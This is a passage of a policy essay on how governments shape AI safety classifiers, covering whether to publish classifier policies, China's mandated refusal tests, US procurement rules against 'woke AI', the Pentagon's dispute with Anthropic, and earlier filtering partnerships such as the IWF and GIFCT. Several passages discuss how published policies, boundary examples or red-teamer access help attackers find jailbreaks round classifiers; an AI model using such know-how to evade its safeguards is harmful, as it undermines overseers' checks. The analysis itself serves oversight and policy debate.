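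In 2023, Meta's researchers tested the first Llama Guard on content that OpenAI had labeled. The classifier did better when they put OpenAI's categories in the prompt, and better still when they added descriptions and examples.

Rerouted biology requests fell 85% after Anthropic rewrote its rules in August 2026, the largest reported change in a working product. But Anthropic retrained the classifier at the same time, and Fable 5 had started with almost all biology requests blocked. The company published neither version of the constitution. It says the new classifier still generally catches harmful content, but doesn't say how often it misses. Outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from better wording and how much from being willing to let more through.

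A better experiment would be to change one sentence of the policy, keep everything else the same, and compare the decisions. An outside researcher could do this cheaply for any published policy with gpt-oss-safeguard. The results could show which phrases are ambiguous before a company trains a filter on them, though they would not predict exactly how Anthropic's classifiers behave.

### The case against publishing

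Companies mainly worry that a published policy would show attackers what to disguise. OpenAI's experience gives this worry some support. Its red-teamers could read the internal safeguard policies and the model's private reasoning, and OpenAI reports that this access gave them a significant advantage in finding jailbreaks. OpenAI does not separate the effect of the policies from that of the reasoning, which may have helped more.

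Some parts of a policy would be dangerous to publish even if no filter existed. OpenAI's map of the critical steps toward a biological weapon could serve as a plan for building one. The company withholds the details of its scenarios for this reason, though it has shown them to selected outsiders for feedback.

Neither argument applies strongly to category names. An attacker gains almost nothing by knowing that OpenAI restricts help with modifying toxins, and could find this out by asking the model. A company can therefore publish its categories, exclusions and error rates while restricting the indicators (the specific signs it treats as suspicious), as the NNSA does with its nuclear list.

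Boundary examples are harder to divide in this way. Honest users need them more than anything else in the policy, but attackers would study them too. An attacker can find the boundary by trial and error, but repeated attempts may lead to a ban, and publishing the examples would remove that risk. How much to publish should depend on the subject. A precise example near the boundary in virology could help someone cause a great many deaths, which isn't true of examples about spam or false voting dates. A company that kept those examples secret would need a different justification.

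If a company or agency publishes only the categories, it could still add indicators without outsiders knowing, as the NNSA could with its list. It could partly solve this by publishing a hash of the restricted list, which is a short digital fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. Outsiders would learn that the list had changed, but not how.

Publishing a policy lets people see its scope and argue about it, but does not by itself keep the policy narrow. China's published standard for generative AI, for example, includes political content among the risks that developers must control.

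### What a complete record would hold

The table lists ten things an outsider would need to judge a classifier policy and shows how far three sets of documents provide them. It leaves out Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, because the developers who install them make most of these decisions, and AILuminate, because it is a test. None of the three sets provides all ten. The biggest gap they share is the role of the state. Where a company mentions a government at all, it does not reveal whether officials contributed to the policy's wording.

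| Item | Anthropic hacking policy and related pages, 2026 | OpenAI biology scheme, 2025–26 | Anthropic safeguards report, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scope | Yes: four tiers with detailed lists | Partly: broad levels | Partly: types of weapon, but no list of forbidden requests |
| Exclusions | Yes | Partly: general explanations | No |
| Boundary examples | Partly: activities, but no sample requests | Partly: a few activities | No: one plainly harmful question |
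| Error rates | No overall rates | Yes: both kinds, from an outside test | Partly: results on test sets, but no rate for live traffic |
| Action on a hit | Yes: Fable 5 tells the user and Anthropic sends the request to a weaker model | Yes: a block, then possible action against the account | Yes: a block |
| Data recipients | Partly: Anthropic keeps data for monitoring, with some exceptions | Partly: human reviewers, and police in extreme cases | No |
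| State contributions | Partly: help in vetting users for the top level of access | Partly: names government partners, but not their influence on the rules | No |
| Owner | Partly: the company and a contact address | Partly: company leaders approve the safeguards | Yes: a named post, the Responsible Scaling Officer, handles major changes |
| Version history | No: new text replaces old | Partly: a dated log of changes to the system card, with none listed for the biology rules | No |

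## What have states asked for beyond weapons and hacking?

China has required AI filters to catch political content since it first set standards for them. The US government has written rules about the politics of the models it buys, and the Pentagon has tried to remove one company's limits on military use. None of these cases shows a state repurposing a co-developed weapons classifier for political ends. The Chinese rules covered politics from the start, the American purchasing rules developed separately from the weapons work, and the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions.

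### China's list of 31 risks

The technical committee TC260 writes China's cybersecurity standards. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) supports the government's rules for public chatbots, under which companies file their services with regulators and submit a safety assessment. The State Administration for Market Regulation's national standard of the same title (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025.

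Both versions list the same 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

The first group covers material that many countries restrict, such as terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. It also covers political offences, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity and harming the national image. Even an accurate report of a famine or a corruption scandal could break the rule against harming the national image. The last item in the group is any other content that laws and regulations prohibit, so the group can grow without a change to the standard.

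Weapons get much less attention. The 2024 version mentions biological and chemical weapons once, among longer-term dangers that companies should watch, and the list of 31 risks doesn't mention them.

The drafters of both versions included Baidu and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. DeepSeek joined them for the 2025 version. The list still included political categories, though Chinese companies had little power to keep them off.

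### How many questions a chatbot must refuse

The standard sets tests based on its list. A company has to build a library of keywords and three banks of questions, then draw samples from the banks and check how its model responds. The numbers are the same in both versions.

| Collection | Minimum size | Required coverage | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 10,000 | The 17 risks in the first two groups | None |
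| Questions that test the safety of answers | 2,000 | All 31 risks | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks, in a sample of 1,000 or more |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | The same 17 risks, with at least 20 questions each | The model refuses at least 95%, in a sample of 300 or more |
| Questions to answer | 500 | Subjects including China's political system, image and history | The model refuses no more than 5%, in a sample of 300 or more |

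With samples of 300, a model passes if it refuses at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the acceptable ones. The second limit covers wrong refusals, on which UK AISI's guidance sets no requirement. But it applies only to questions that the company has put in the acceptable bank, so refusing a question about a protest counts as a success if that question is in the forbidden bank.

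The limit also stops a company from making its chatbot avoid politics altogether. The chatbot has to answer questions about the political system and "heroic martyrs" without harming the national image. Together, these tests reward a model that gives the approved answer.

The state chooses the subjects and pass marks, and the company writes the questions. Under the 2024 version, a company may also run the assessment itself, but at least three people in positions of responsibility, including its legal representative, must sign the report. The signers have a personal reason to put doubtful questions in the forbidden bank. They can also easily meet the 5% limit by filling the acceptable bank with simple questions, since neither version requires the company to publish its questions.

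A rule for specialised models further widens the range of questions refused. If an acceptable subject falls outside a model's field, the company can leave it out of the bank of acceptable questions, but must then add it to the questions to refuse. A chatbot for engineers might therefore have to refuse a harmless question about Chinese history.

The restrictions also cover users and training data. Under the 2024 version, companies are to take measures such as suspending service to users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 version lets each company set the number, provided it tells users the rule. Under both versions, a company may not train on a source if more than 5% of the source's content is illegal or unhealthy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft companion standard on training data. According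 to CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, the draft's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

It is less clear how strictly regulators apply these standards. The 2025 version puts the list of risks and the refusal rates in appendices marked "for reference", although the 90% pass mark is also in the main text. CSET's translators doubt that the more stringent measures are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely. But the 2025 version is meant to support the filing process, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to treat the reference figures as requirements.

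### What studies of Chinese models have found

In a 2026 study, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's refused 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama each refused fewer than 3%. The answers the Chinese models did give tended to be shorter and less accurate.

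These figures do not show that DeepSeek or Baidu broke the 5% limit, because nobody outside the companies knows which bank each question would belong to. They also cannot show how much of the difference comes from the standard. Chinese websites were censored long before chatbots existed, so a model trained on them would have learned less about some events even without a safety test. But the Chinese models also refused more often when the researchers asked in English, which suggests that censored Chinese text is not the whole explanation.

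The US government has also tested Chinese models for political content. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. The test covered answers, not refusals, and led to no rule about what Americans may ask. But CAISI also tests American companies' weapons safeguards by attacking them, so the same centre has now worked on both weapons safeguards and political content.

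### The American order against "woke AI"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Trump, 2025) told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them not to manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

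The order gives two examples of what it is meant to prevent. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. Since the second example is a refusal, a filter that blocks too much can violate the order, as can a model that answers badly.

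The best defence of the order is its limited reach. It applies to what the government buys, and it acknowledges that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold privately. It also lets a developer build in an ideological judgment if the user asks for it or can readily find out about it. A company can therefore comply in part by publishing its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question.

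President Trump defended the order in blunter terms when he signed it. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. He also urged all American companies to reject Marxism in their technology, which goes well beyond federal purchasing. EFF argued in 2025 that government contracts can push companies to change their models in ways that also affect ordinary users. That is plausible because maintaining one model costs less than maintaining two, though a company could also give the government a separate system prompt.

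The order's definition of neutrality is one-sided. It names one set of ideas as a dogma but names none from the political right. It also counts the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of the problem. Taken literally, this could make a model less likely to explain concepts that many social scientists use.

### What vendors must show, and who judges it

The White House budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats the two principles but leaves out the reference to DEI. At a minimum, an agency has to ask a vendor for four things:

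- its acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, risks and test results
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the results of bias tests and the types of output that safety filters restrict. Companies that resell another developer's model may have to disclose any classifiers they have added. An agency could learn more about a filter from these requests than most companies tell the public, but the memo does not require anyone to publish the answers.

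Each agency judges for itself whether a model is neutral. If it finds a violation that the vendor refuses to correct, it can end the contract, and under Trump's order the vendor then pays for removing the model. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the rules mainly as disclosure duties.

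Agencies have since written different tests of neutrality into their contracts. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is more even-handed than Trump's order but also more demanding. Its clause bars a model's answers from promoting or disadvantaging "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless a user asks for a particular perspective. The clause omits the order's exception for judgments that users can readily find out about.

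No useful model could meet a literal reading of that standard, because an accurate answer about vaccines puts some viewpoints at a disadvantage. The same clause also requires accurate answers, so someone, often the contracting officer, will have to decide which requirement comes first.

The department also requires contractors to test for bias, for example by making the same request about opposite political sides and comparing the answers. The government must approve the tests, but the clause doesn't make clear who writes them. If officials find systematic bias, the contractor must propose a remedy at its own expense, and the remedy can include new safeguards. If the contractor doesn't fix the problem, officials can withhold payment or suspend parts of the system.

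This clause comes closest to connecting political rules with the work on weapons classifiers, because it also covers contracts of the NNSA, the agency that wrote Anthropic's list of nuclear warning signs. The agency is the only connection, since the clause applies to systems the department buys and does not mention the nuclear list or the filters that companies run for the public.

### From "unbiased AI" to "reasonable efforts"

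The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, moved in the opposite direction. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of the agency's draft contract clause, including the "unbiased AI principles". The final version mostly drops that phrase, along with a ban on building in partisan judgments. Contractors now have to make "reasonable efforts" to get factual and objective answers from their models, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

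GSA kept broad powers to check the results. Officials can run automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chooses. They can also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed a performance problem. A company may therefore find it easier to agree to the new wording but still find it hard to predict how GSA will enforce it.

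The GSA's AI contract clause took effect on 19 October. It takes precedence over conflicting company policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Contractors were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026).

The Pentagon issued templates for its own contracts the next day. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance with the White House rules is mandatory, but buyers can adapt the language to the risk of each purchase. The budget office had told agencies to update their procedures by 11 March, more than seven months earlier.

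As of late 2026, no agency appears to have publicly cancelled a contract, withheld payment or demanded a change to a filter under these rules. Companies may still have quietly changed their models to avoid trouble, which would leave no enforcement record. The two-year memo may expire before any agency decides a disputed case.

### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over what the military could use Claude for. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. The company relaxed some of its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

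The following January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's account of what followed. On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. The label also prevents defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

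The government argues first that elected leaders and Congress decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier that can veto lawful operations takes part of that decision without having been elected. The department also argued that relying on such a supplier was dangerous because the company might interfere with software that soldiers depended on. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) reports that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called an early court win "a resounding victory for military readiness".

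Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which can combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of a person's life. If he is right, a policy of allowing "any lawful use" offers little protection against this kind of surveillance.

In court, Anthropic focused on the punishment. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer told the judges the department could simply stop buying Claude if the product did not meet its needs. Instead, the department had used a label that the government normally reserves for companies from countries it regards as adversaries. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, describes the statute as rarely used.

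This argument is strong because it holds even if the government's main point is right. The Pentagon can choose suppliers that share its view of military authority without declaring the others a security risk. The Pentagon's best answer is that Claude was already in its own systems and its contractors', so ending its own purchases would not have removed the software everywhere.

### Two courts, two answers

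The department had relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued, the Washington Examiner reports in *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). According to MeriTalk, the appeals judges thought Anthropic faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", while a suspension would involve judges in military purchasing during a war.

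In its final judgment in August, the San Francisco court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied the company a fair process. The court doubted that officials feared sabotage, because the department kept seeking a contract after the challenged actions. Officials had also considered using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

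The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for a 2–1 majority, held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in its systems as a security risk covered by the statute. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. One outside brief supported the government and fifteen supported Anthropic, including one from retired military leaders and one from employees of OpenAI and Google.

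Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the two rulings can coexist because they concern different legal powers. Neither ruling settles whether a company or the state should decide which military uses of a model are acceptable. But the appeals ruling makes it riskier for a company to insist on limits, because the Pentagon can now cite a decision upholding its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

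The restrictions remained in place in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full appeals court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who controls OpenAI's safeguards at the Pentagon

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February, within days of Anthropic's refusal. It published an account of the deal and some of the contract's language. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, subject to safety and oversight rules. The uses OpenAI said it would not support include mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. It soon added wording against the deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

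According to that account, OpenAI keeps full discretion over its safety systems. It runs the models in the cloud, can operate and update its own classifiers, and has staff with security clearances involved in the work. This gives OpenAI practical control that a contractual ban alone would not, because its classifiers can detect or stop a request from the department as it happens.

The two parts of the agreement could conflict. If officials considered a surveillance request lawful and OpenAI's classifier blocked it, the department could argue that the company was denying it a use the contract allows. OpenAI could reply that the contract leaves the safeguards to the company. The public has seen only extracts, so outsiders cannot tell whose reading would prevail.

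The two uses in dispute are also hard for a classifier to identify. A request to summarise 10,000 phone records may look the same whether the records belong to foreign soldiers or American protesters. Telling these cases apart requires knowing where the data came from, and in classified work that information may come only from the customer whose use the classifier is checking.

### More refusals for the public, fewer for the state

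China's standard adds refusals for everyone who uses a public chatbot, while the Pentagon wanted to remove limits only for itself, leaving Claude's answers to everyone else unchanged. This difference affects who can discover a mistake. A student whose history question goes unanswered knows that something has blocked it and can compare the response with another model's, but people whose records a military analyst feeds into a model never see the exchange.

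Complaint channels therefore help only in the first situation. The Chinese standard requires companies to accept complaints from users, and the American purchasing rules require a way to report biased answers. Neither would alert a person who was the subject of someone else's request. To alert that person, an independent inspector would need access to logs of the state's requests and the model's actions.

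One government can also demand both looser and stricter safeguards. In February 2026, the Trump administration demanded fewer limits on its own use of Claude, and in June it used export controls to obtain a stricter hacking filter on Fable 5 for the public. An official could defend both demands on security grounds, since the military needs capable tools and its enemies should not have them. But a company that gives the government the final say over its safeguards would have to accept both kinds of change, and ordinary users would see only the stricter public filter.

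## How did rules spread in content moderation partnerships?

AI classifiers that companies build with governments are less than two years old, so they have little track record. Internet companies have run filters with help from charities, police and governments for much longer. The best-documented cases concern child abuse images, terrorist propaganda and music that police linked to gang violence.

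### A filter for child abuse pages

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that keeps a list of web pages showing child sexual abuse. *The IWF Blocking List* (Clayton, 2009) dates the charity to 1996, when it focused on images on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. British internet providers use the list to stop customers from opening the pages, and BT built a filter called Cleanfeed to do this. The law defines the category of material, and IWF analysts decide which pages fall within it. Only the IWF and the companies that receive the list can see it, because a public list would help people find the images.

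In December 2008 someone complained about the Wikipedia page on *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the German band Scorpions whose original sleeve showed a naked girl. IT Pro's *ISPs censor Wikipedia over child porn pic* reports that an analyst assessed the image under British sentencing guidelines and judged it potentially illegal. The IWF then added the page to its list. According to *2008 IWF action*, an account on Wikipedia's administrators' noticeboard, this affected 95% of British home internet users.

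The block also unintentionally stopped many people in Britain from editing any page on Wikipedia. Providers sent their customers' visits to the site through a few shared machines, so huge numbers of people appeared to come from the same few internet addresses. Wikipedia uses internet addresses to keep out vandals, and it could no longer tell one anonymous visitor from another.

Wikipedia objected, and the IWF reversed its decision within days. It still considered the image potentially illegal, according to *Internet Watch Foundation U-Turns on Wikipedia Block* (MarkJ, 2008). *IWF Removes Wikipedia Blacklisting in UK* (York, 2008) reports that the IWF took the page off its blacklist because the picture had been widely available for so long. Wikipedia had thousands of volunteers to notice the problem, but the owner of a small website might have seen only a fall in visitors.

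The Wikipedia block was a disputed use of the filter's original category. The filter was extended to a new category in 2011, when six film studios asked the High Court in London to make BT use the Cleanfeed technology against Newzbin2, a website that helped people find pirated films. The court granted the injunction, which *NewzBin2* (2011), a note in a law journal, describes as the first of its kind against an internet provider.

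BT argued that an order to block Newzbin2 would force it to monitor its customers and would violate freedom of expression. The judge rejected both objections because the block would work automatically, without detailed inspection of customers' data, and because copyright law gave providers enough warning that a court might order one, as Mondaq's *ISPs are the new targets in copyright infringement cases* explains. The final order gave BT 14 days to block the site and made it pay for the work. *Court gives UK ISP BT 14 days to block the Newzbin2* (MarkJ, 2011) reports that the order also covered any other address the site's operators might use.

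The IWF never added copyright-infringing sites to its own list. The studios had to find a law that allowed blocking for copyright infringement, BT could argue against it, and the judge published his reasons. The court process made the expansion visible but did not prevent it. According to Mondaq's commentary, the ruling would probably open the way to blocking other sites.

### A shared database of terrorist content

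Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Its best-known tool is a database of hashes, the digital fingerprints of files. A member that finds a terrorist video can add its hash, and other members can then look for copies without receiving the video. GIFCT explains that some hashes match only identical files, while others also match similar-looking ones. Each member decides what to do about a match under its own rules.

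The companies hesitated before they built the database. In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, the legal scholar evelyn Douek (2020) quotes a technology executive who feared that once governments heard of it, "they would all come knocking". But European legislators were threatening new laws after the attacks in Paris and Brussels, and by the end of 2016 the companies had announced the project.

The rules began with a category that governments had already agreed on. According to GIFCT (2021), the companies needed common ground, so they limited their shared database to material connected with organisations on a United Nations sanctions list. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) identifies this as the list for al-Qaida and Islamic State. This limit kept the database narrow but excluded most material from white supremacist violence, such as the tract that a gunman posted before he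 killed 23 people in El Paso in 2019.

GIFCT has since widened the rules several times:

| Date | Addition | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Footage that attackers film or livestream themselves | The attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand |
| After 2021 | Attackers' manifestos, branded propaganda documents and links to listed material | A review of the rules with outside experts |
| Planned for 2026 | Sharing of signals other than hashes, under a new confidentiality agreement | Requests from investigators at member companies |

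*Human Rights Assessment* (Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan, 2021) examined these rules for BSR, a consultancy. GIFCT paid for the study, but BSR kept editorial control. The study warned that the database would go on focusing on Muslims if GIFCT kept the UN list, and that the rules could slide into covering hate speech and nonviolent extremism if GIFCT went beyond it. It recommended defining the category by behavior instead of group membership, with clear limits. GIFCT has largely moved to such a system.

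The assessment also addressed the fear that governments would try to get content added to the database. Governments could not add hashes themselves, and the assessment recommended keeping it that way. If an official suggested an item, someone would review it against the rules and attach a label naming the government. GIFCT would then publish how many suggestions each government made and how many GIFCT accepted. Its 2025 report does not include these counts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the database came from government suggestions.

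Governments formally advise GIFCT. Australia is a vice-chair of its advisory committee, which Germany and the Netherlands joined recently. The American digital rights group CDT and 15 other organisations explained in a letter why they had refused to apply for seats (CDT, 2020). They feared that officials would use GIFCT to get lawful speech removed under the companies' own rules. They also objected that outsiders could not check whether the database was suppressing journalism or evidence of war crimes.

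Checking GIFCT's hash database is difficult because a hash cannot be turned back into a picture. The original files stay with the companies, which may have to delete them under privacy law. An archive of the originals is possible in principle. Tech Against Terrorism's *Understanding hash list sizes* describes one with 53,990 files behind a separate list. But Allison-Hope and colleagues found that legal barriers to keeping removed material could prevent a full review of GIFCT's database. In its later *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, GIFCT promised to improve transparency and accuracy through 2025, but its report for that year does not mention an independent audit.

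By the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items. About 92% of the hashes had a label for the type of behaviour involved. Of the labelled hashes, 76% were for glorifying terrorist acts and only 2% for imminent, credible threats. Deciding what glorifies an attack takes more judgement than checking whether a group is on a UN list. Members had left feedback on only about 2% of all hashes, so although nearly all of it was favourable, it is weak evidence about the rest.

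### Police requests under a platform's own rules

Police can also get material removed without a shared list. Europol, the European Union's police agency, and several national forces have referral units that look for terrorist material online and ask platforms to check it against their terms of service. The platform defines what is prohibited, the police choose what to report, and the platform decides whether to remove it. Since a referral is a request and not an order, no judge has to approve it.

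Referral units can make obvious mistakes. Douek describes an April 2019 notice in which the French unit told the Internet Archive, a digital library, that more than 500 of its web addresses were terrorist propaganda. They included a page of Project Gutenberg's public domain books and a large collection of Grateful Dead recordings. The Archive could see that the notice was wrong, but a company would find it harder to catch a mistake about a video in a language that none of its staff speak.

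London's Metropolitan Police made a more difficult request in January 2022. It emailed Meta about "Secrets Not Safe", a song by the rapper Chinx (OS), and warned that the song could provoke retaliation between gangs. The song is drill, a kind of rap that often describes local feuds and is popular with young Black people in Britain. The police did not claim that the song broke any law.

The Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022) explains how Meta then found that the song broke its rules. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. Meta bans "veiled threats", and its internal guidance requires two signals before staff can treat a post as one. The first can be a reference to past violence, which Meta found in a line about a 2017 shooting. The second is evidence from someone with local knowledge that the reference is threatening. The police, who had reported the song, also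 supplied this evidence.

After the police wrote to Meta, the company removed a clip that a music promotion account had posted on Instagram, along with 52 other posts. It also added the clip to a bank of forbidden media, and its software automatically removed another 112 copies over the next seven months. Meta did not tell the promotion account's owner that the police were involved. The owner appealed, which Meta's system should not have allowed for this kind of decision, and an ordinary reviewer restored the post. The police wrote again, Meta removed the post a second time, and the artist lost his whole account.

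The Board overturned the decision. It accepted that police may know things a platform doesn't, and that London had a serious problem with gun and knife crime. But it found no good evidence that a song about a shooting five years earlier posed a credible threat. Meta had also misread the lyrics. It took "mash" to mean cannabis, while the Board's experts took it to mean a gun.

The Board used freedom of information law to find out how common such requests were. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the Metropolitan Police sent social media and streaming companies 992 requests to review or remove music, all of them about drill, and 879 led to removals. Only 28 of the requests went to Meta's platforms. The police had first reported a total of 286. The Board also asked what criteria the police used to protect free expression. They replied that they held no information on this, but that they reviewed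 each item case by case.

The police may have chosen strong cases, so a removal rate of 89% does not prove that platforms obeyed them without thinking, although the song that the Board examined was not a strong case. Meta's public reports could not show whether it did so, because they included removals under local law but left out requests that officials made under Meta's own rules.

### Why a filter attracts new uses

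Once a company has done the hard work of building a filter, it can usually add to it with little effort. BT already had Cleanfeed when the studios went to court, and Meta removed 112 posts by adding one entry to its media bank. Douek quotes Hany Farid, who helped develop PhotoDNA, the hashing system that many companies use against child abuse images, warning that the technology is "agnostic as to what it searches for and removes". A company that has a filter must defend refusing a new demand on principle, because it can no longer say that it has no practical way to comply.

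Private rules make expansion even easier. The film studios needed a statute, a hearing and a judge to get one website blocked, while the Metropolitan Police only had to email Meta, because Meta could apply a rule its users had already accepted. A platform's rules can also forbid much more than the law does, so an official can ask a company to remove speech that the state could not ban.

Douek calls the resulting arrangements "content cartels", meaning agreements between platforms to remove material or users without adequate oversight. In her account, companies first cooperate against something almost everyone condemns, and critics accept this because the category is narrow. People then cite that success as a reason to cooperate on a less clear-cut subject. Cooperation on child abuse images led to cooperation on terrorist content in this way, and by 2020 politicians and researchers were proposing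 similar efforts on foreign propaganda, faked videos and hate speech.

She worries most about mistakes. If one platform wrongly labels a video as terrorist content, a shared database can spread the mistake to many others, and the person who posted the video may never learn which company was responsible. Cooperation can also make a doubtful judgement look like a technical finding. A user who reads that several companies matched a hash may not realise that they all relied on one employee's opinion.

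Small companies have the best reason to want shared lists. YouTube spent more than $100 million on its system for finding copyright violations, which a new website could never afford. Douek gives the example of JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site that one man in Poland ran alone. Supporters of Islamic State used it heavily, and he could not read Arabic well enough to moderate their posts. Without GIFCT's database, he might have had to remove everything in Arabic. The database let him remove known propaganda and leave the rest, so in this case a shared list probably protected speech. Shared rules may also help a small firm resist jawboning (informal government pressure to restrict speech) by giving it an established process to point to.

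Critics reply that small firms will delete every match because they cannot afford to check them. The evidence on this is mixed. People familiar with small companies told Allison-Hope and colleagues that many lack the technology to automate removals, so they review matches by hand. But small firms relied on the database more than large ones did, and a few large companies had supplied most of its hashes. Even small firms that check each match may therefore end up applying YouTube's or Facebook's definition of terrorism.

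Douek wants companies to keep cooperating, but with independent oversight from the start. GIFCT's history supports her on oversight, because its database grew much faster than anyone's ability to inspect it. Her fear that its categories would keep expanding has so far proved only partly right. GIFCT has gone well beyond the UN list, but its published criteria still cover only terrorism and violent extremism, not hate speech in general.

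### Hashes and AI classifiers

The comparison with AI is limited because a hash only matches a file that someone has already found, or a close copy of it, whereas a classifier can flag new material based on its meaning. Meta's 112 automatic removals all involved the same clip. If Meta had trained a classifier to treat that clip as a veiled threat, the classifier might also have removed other drill songs, including ones recorded later.

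A hash database also keeps a record of what is added to it. GIFCT can report that it gained about 123,500 hashes in a year, and a member can withdraw an entry that turns out to be wrong. A classifier, by contrast, can start refusing different questions while its list of categories stays the same. Its developer might label some borderline examples differently, lower the threshold or train the classifier on new jailbreaks. To undo a change that came from training examples, the developer would have to find out which ones caused it and retrain the classifier.

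Classifiers do have some advantages over hash databases. A hash cannot distinguish a propaganda video from an identical copy that a human rights group has posted as evidence, while a classifier that reads the surrounding text might. Classifiers are also easier for outsiders to test. To check a hash database, they need the original files, which may be illegal to possess, but they can test a chatbot's classifier by sending invented questions and recording which ones are refused. They can detect unannounced changes by repeating the same questions every month. This works only if the classifier visibly blocks requests, and Anthropic's nuclear classifier appears to flag conversations silently instead.

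Adding a subject to a trained classifier takes more work than adding a hash to a list, because the developer has to retrain the classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard needs no retraining, so a new paragraph in the policy may be enough. AI companies therefore face the same temptation to add subjects as BT and Meta, though the amount of work involved depends on the safeguard's design.

AI companies have not yet built anything like GIFCT's database for their classifiers, so the mistakes of Anthropic's nuclear classifier, for example, stay within one company. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, but GIFCT does not list it among the members that use the hash database. Most of those members deal with material that users post. A shared AI classifier would help small developers as GIFCT helped JustPaste.it, but every developer that used it would have the same blind spots and wrong refusals.

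State influence over AI safeguards would also be harder to trace. The Metropolitan Police had to send a new request for each song or group of songs, so the Oversight Board could count 992 requests. An official who persuaded an AI company to change one sentence of a classifier policy could affect far more conversations with a single request.

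## What limits were tried in disputes over lawful access?

Lawful access means legally authorised state access to private communications or stored data. Police with a warrant can ask a company for a suspect's messages, but the company may be unable to read them if they are encrypted. Governments have repeatedly asked companies to build lawful access into their products. However, a capability built for one lawful purpose can be used for others. Police could use software that opens a murderer's phone to open a journalist's, and a scanner that finds child abuse images could also be used to find protest posters. Much of the argument is therefore about how to restrict the capability to its original purpose.

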